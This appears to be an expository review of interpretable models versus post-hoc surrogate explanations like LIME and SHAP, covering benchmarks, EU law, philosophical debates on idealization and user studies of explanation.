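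Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. She adds that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent where outcomes are not noisy. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not random, for example, so a more complicated model can keep getting closer to the right answer.

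### Accuracy on tabular data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones on a standard collection of tabular datasets. Much of the recent evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each feature and a surface for some pairs of features, then adds up their values. With a pair term, it could represent the loan model in which steady income and a clean payment record count only when an applicant has both.

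*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared sixteen kinds of model, including the EBM, on 51 datasets chosen to represent real tasks. It rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000 points. After tuning, the EBM scored 1,236, above a tuned random forest (1,150) but below XGBoost (1,409) and CatBoost (1,475), two popular methods that combine many decision trees. The 239-point gap means CatBoost should beat the EBM about 80% of the time.

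Elo ratings show how often one model beats another but not by how much. TabArena also reports how far each model's error is from the lowest error any method achieved on the same dataset. On average, the lowest error was 15.0% below the tuned EBM's and 7.8% below CatBoost's. For example, if the EBM's error were 0.20, a 15% gap would put the lowest error at 0.17. A lender might accept the larger error in return for a model it can check, but a hospital screening for a deadly disease might not.

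*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) gives a more favourable result. On a collection of regression datasets, an EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost but behind TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. However, the researchers used a pretrained network, itself a black box, to choose which pairs of features to include in the EBM.

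Rudin objects in general to comparing models on fixed datasets. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and improving the features. TabArena leaves out this work, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that constructing new features could change the ranking. Rudin gives a reason why a readable model can lead to better data, but a team can then train a black box on the improved data too.

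The readability of EBMs is also debatable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that their curves and surfaces are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative adds up 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. On bike rental data, its typical prediction error was 66, about a third lower than that of an EBM without feature pairs (100) but about a third higher than that of an EBM with them (49). Accuracy and readability did conflict here, although all three models count as interpretable.

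### Images and language

Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy. Her example is a network with an added prototype layer, which during training picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new bird, the network measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The prototypes are part of the calculation, so the explanation is not post hoc. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from, though harder to train. But only the last step is readable, because a deep network still computes the similarities. A user who sees that two patches match may not know whether the network matched them by colour or by shape.

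Black boxes are even harder to replace in language. Rudin writes in her 2025 paper that "unimaginably complex neural network models" currently dominate both vision and language, which she attributes to the lack of noise in such problems. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training Steerling-8B, a language model with some interpretability designed in. It passes its internal representation through a layer of human-readable concepts before choosing words. The researchers compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts for this layer. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that they do not capture.

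Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the concept layer reduced performance by an amount that did not grow as the researchers scaled up training. These results are evidence against a steep trade-off between interpretability and performance, but the benchmark comparison was with other small models rather than the leading ones. As in the prototype networks, an ordinary deep network does most of the computation before the readable layer.

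Researchers still build surrogates for language models that nobody designed to be readable. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced some of a language model's layers with a more readable imitation, in which only a few features are active at a time. The modified model gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. To explain the response to a single prompt, the researchers add a correction for the imitation's errors and reuse other parts of the original's computation, which makes the two outputs identical. The method guarantees this match, as with SHAP's local accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that the imitation may still reach its outputs differently. They therefore alter the corresponding features inside the original model and check whether its output changes as the imitation predicts. LIME and SHAP cannot run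 this test because they use only inputs and outputs.

### Rudin's policy proposals and EU law

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. Companies would lose income, since few courts would pay to license a model that consists of three rules. She therefore suggests paying companies a lump sum to develop models that then become public. She concedes that the ban could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

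Much would depend on what counts as the same performance. If any measurable advantage justified a black box, the TabArena results suggest that CatBoost would often qualify. Since good interpretable models are hard to find, a company that searched half-heartedly could truthfully report that it had found none. Rudin's weaker proposal sets no threshold. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the difference justified the secrecy or complexity.

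EU law requires explanations but not interpretable models. Case C-203/22 arose when a phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A surrogate that relied on different features from the original model would arguably fail this test too, because it would not describe the procedure actually applied. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of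 system. Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires a company to find out whether an interpretable model would have done as well.

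## Whether an inexact surrogate can give understanding

When a black box outperforms every interpretable model, a surrogate may be the only account of it that people can follow. Whether an inexact surrogate helps them depends on what they want to understand.

| What someone may want to understand | Example | Whether fidelity bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model will output | The score that a given applicant will get | Yes, for inputs like those used to measure it |
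| Which features move the output | Whether losing her job would lower her score | Only if those inputs include cases in which that feature changes and the others stay the same |
| How the model computes the output | Whether it reads her income or another feature that tracks income | Not by itself, because different computations can give the same outputs |
| How the world works | Whether a steady income makes people more likely to repay | No, because fidelity compares the surrogate only with the model |

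### The ideal gas analogy

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote a 2021 article by Babic and colleagues that dismissed such explanations as "fool's gold" offering only "ersatz" understanding. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) combined this criticism with Rudin's into what he calls the rationalization objection:

- A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
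- Its outputs do not always match the black box's.
- An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the black box.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults. But he denies that the faults rule out significant understanding, because many successful scientific models have them too. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood in such a model an idealization.

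His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other, and the van der Waals equation corrects for both. For carbon dioxide at 77 °C and atmospheric pressure, the two formulas differ by about 0.3%. If the gas is compressed to a fifth of a litre per mole, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 55% higher than the van der Waals equation does. The ideal gas law is never exactly true of a real gas, but students who learn it still understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside.

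Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help in similar ways. LIME replaces a network that nobody can follow with a short linear formula. It gives unimportant features a weight of zero, much as the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and this signals that they make no important difference. LIME also concentrates on one pattern at the expense of others, as biologists do when they explain why vampire bats share food. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes the effects of chance and isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME leaves out the effects of drastic changes to the input, because a loan applicant can more easily act on advice about small changes.

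Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and can be manipulated, so successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes only that an inexact surrogate can in principle give understanding.

That conclusion is plausible, but the loan model that requires both a steady income and a clean payment record shows how the analogy can fail. The gas law omits interactions between molecules where they hardly matter, whereas SHAP's surrogate omits the interaction that determines the score. It therefore understates by half how much the applicant's score would fall if she lost her job. Physicists also know when the gas law stops working, but an applicant who receives two SHAP values doesn't know when the surrogate does.

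### When a falsehood is acceptable

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false model can be useful and asks how to tell a good idealization from a deceptive one. She gives the example of a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it counted nitrogen from roads only within 5 km of the source, but nitrogen from farms over much longer distances. The modellers later dropped this simplification because it put too much blame on farms.

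Sullivan asks whether an idealization suits its purpose, whether there is a good justification for the method behind it, whether it passes a suitable test, and whether its users know its limits. For LIME and SHAP, she adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's standard, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. She considers three ways to test this, where $b$ is the black box and $e$ the surrogate:

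- Map: the two give the same output for every input, so $b(x) = e(x)$ for all $x$.
- Elimination: removing any set of features $Y$ that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged, so $b(X - Y) = b(X)$.
- Probability: one of the other tests holds with a probability above some threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail the map test. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best explanation method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. But the map test covers all inputs, while LIME only tries to match the black box near one input. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies the elimination test, though she takes successful attacks on LIME and SHAP as a sign that the two methods would not pass it reliably. A 2016 word-deletion test by LIME's developers came close to such an experiment, and LIME did well in it. Sullivan's case is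 therefore weaker for LIME's intended local use than for global claims about a model.

The elimination test can also be too lenient. Suppose the loan application includes a phone number that the model doesn't use. SHAP assigns it a value of zero, and removing it changes nothing, so SHAP passes. But SHAP's values don't show the interaction between income and payment record. The map test would reveal it, because the surrogate's output differs from the model's for anyone who meets only one of those conditions. Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may have to pass both tests.

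One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several imperfect models together. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses. An auditor could likewise combine LIME and SHAP with counterfactual explanations, which describe small changes to the input that would reverse a decision. Combining them would require a rule for weighing conflicting results, and Sullivan doubts it would suit ordinary users, who can find several explanations confusing.

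She also recommends matching the explanation to its purpose. Advice on how to get a loan next time can leave out the main reason for the refusal if the applicant cannot change it. But the lender must then present it as advice, not as an account of how the model decided.

### Understanding as a practical ability

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez prefers simple global surrogates, such as short decision trees, to local methods like LIME. He argues that users cannot work out from scattered local results alone what the model would do in other cases, whereas each branch of a tree describes such a case.

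Páez denies that these surrogates are idealizations in Strevens's sense. Several surrogates can be equally accurate while using different features, and they cannot all have found the features that made the difference. However, the black box performs one definite computation, so there may still be a right surrogate even though accuracy cannot identify it.

He therefore values a surrogate for what it enables people to do. In his view, someone understands a model if she can use it and reason correctly about what it would do if things were different. A surrogate contributes to this understanding if its performance is reasonably close to the black box's and tests show that users can interpret it. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the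 tree than with a list of rules.

Researchers trained two of his other examples directly on data, so they are not surrogates in the usual sense. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and on 165,000 cases it performed as well as random forests with 64 features. This is better evidence for Rudin's view that a readable model can replace a black box than for the value of imitating one.

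In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of reasons is often enough for people who want to judge whether a decision was justified, if it also tracks how the system behaves. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its circuits.

Tracking is a demanding condition. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, but is really worried about how it would affect their own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, "your income was too low" misleads an applicant if the model would refuse her at any income. A surrogate has to be right about how the model's decision would change if the inputs changed, and agreement on past cases does not guarantee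 that.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine on the ground that they can improve doctors' functional understanding, the philosophers' term for knowing what something does without knowing how. They argue that a doctor who can predict how a change in a patient's data would affect the output has some causal understanding of the system and can better decide how much weight to give it. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at such predictions.

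### Tests on people

LIME's developers ran one of the earliest experiments. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes caused by the background, and asked whether the students trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again.

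| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the students saw the explanations second, so some of the change could have come from looking a second time. The study also used only a bad classifier, so the results do not show whether explanations would have made students distrust a good one too.

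Another experiment used the newsgroup classifier, which scored 94.0% on the original test set but only 57.3% on a new collection of religious and atheist websites. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone choosing by test-set score would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites. Lay people recruited online, 100 for each explanation method, compared explanations of the two classifiers' predictions and were good at picking the one that did better on the websites. They did best with LIME, but a simpler method also worked, and the experiment had no comparison group that chose without explanations.

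In both experiments, people could see that something was wrong because they already knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf and that email headers have nothing to do with religion. Irrelevant features would be harder to recognize in a credit model, because few people know which features ought to matter. The experiments show that explanations can expose an irrelevant feature, but they did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's outputs on new cases.

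Hatherley and colleagues also cite *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with explanations. All the radiologists saw an AI system's score for each of 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. One randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap of the areas most relevant to each score. That group performed 4.7 percentage points better than the other radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a similar experiment, factory workers inspecting circuit boards performed 7.7 points better with explanations.

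The random assignment makes this good evidence that heatmaps can improve experts' work. It is weaker evidence that they improve understanding of the model, which the experiments did not measure. A heatmap could help a radiologist by showing where to look, even if it revealed little about how the network reached its score. The study also did not test LIME or SHAP.

Other medical results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a research review, found that explanations and information about uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI or perform worse than with the AI's output alone.

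Researchers can measure understanding more directly by asking people to predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, then predict what the model would do if the input changed. The counterfactual version is closer to what a rejected applicant needs to know.

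Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation to test how much it matters if an explanation is partly wrong. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each graph had a highlighted region that was supposed to show what the AI had used. Because the researchers had designed the AI's rule, they could make the highlighting overlap with the region the AI actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

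People predicted the AI less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study does not establish that small errors are harmless. Even with 100% correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Less accurate highlighting reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score by a similar amount.

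Some participants predicted the AI's outputs well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. People can thus predict a model's outputs without knowing how it produces them, just as a surrogate can match those outputs by a different method. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. The task was artificial and designed to exclude prior knowledge, so experts working in their own field might do better.

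The form of an explanation matters too. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports how well people predicted an AI's outputs using different reasoning strategies. On mushroom data, those who followed a chain of rules were right 74.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who estimated a calculation and 49.4% for those who relied on feature attributions. But on wine data, those who relied on attributions were right about 75% of the time, so the best form may depend on the task.

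### From the model to the world

Many scientists use LIME and SHAP to learn about the world rather than about a model. For instance, they train a model to predict a disease and treat the features with the largest attributions as clues to the disease's causes. Oh and Jin argue that this inference fails even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. A reliable model's predictions match what happens, but the model may not reach them the way the world produces the outcomes, even if the explanation is faithful to the model.

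Suppose a model predicts storms perfectly from barometer readings, and an explanation correctly reports that it relies on the barometer. Forcing the needle down would change the model's forecast but would not cause a storm. A more detailed explanation would only reveal more about the model. A meteorologist needs evidence from outside the model, such as an established theory or an experiment, to learn what causes storms.

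Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest how something might work, provided that scientists have outside evidence or can test the suggestion. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had put more emphasis on this benefit, arguing that even approximate explanations can advance science if researchers state the explanations' limits and test the resulting hypotheses. The two papers are compatible, since a faithful explanation can be a good source of hypotheses without being evidence that they are true.

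A surrogate can also lose the predictive accuracy that made the black box worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and an ordinary linear regression to the actual costs. The surrogate had high fidelity, accounting for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it accounted for only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The ordinary regression accounted for 78% and the network for 87%.

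The surrogate predictably came last, because no linear formula can predict the costs better than ordinary regression on the data used to fit it. The size of the gap is more informative, because it can't be inferred from the fidelity of 92%. Someone who wanted a simple account of insurance costs would have done better to ignore the network and fit the regression. Among the datasets for which Eshbaugh reports an ordinary regression, this is the only one where the regression beat the surrogate.

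In Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices, one could not even tell from fidelity whether the network or its surrogate predicted better. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and measured the typical prediction error of both models. Within that range, the network's error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. On the top 10% of incomes, which were not in the network's training data, the network's error was 0.93 and the surrogate's was lower, at 0.84. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups.
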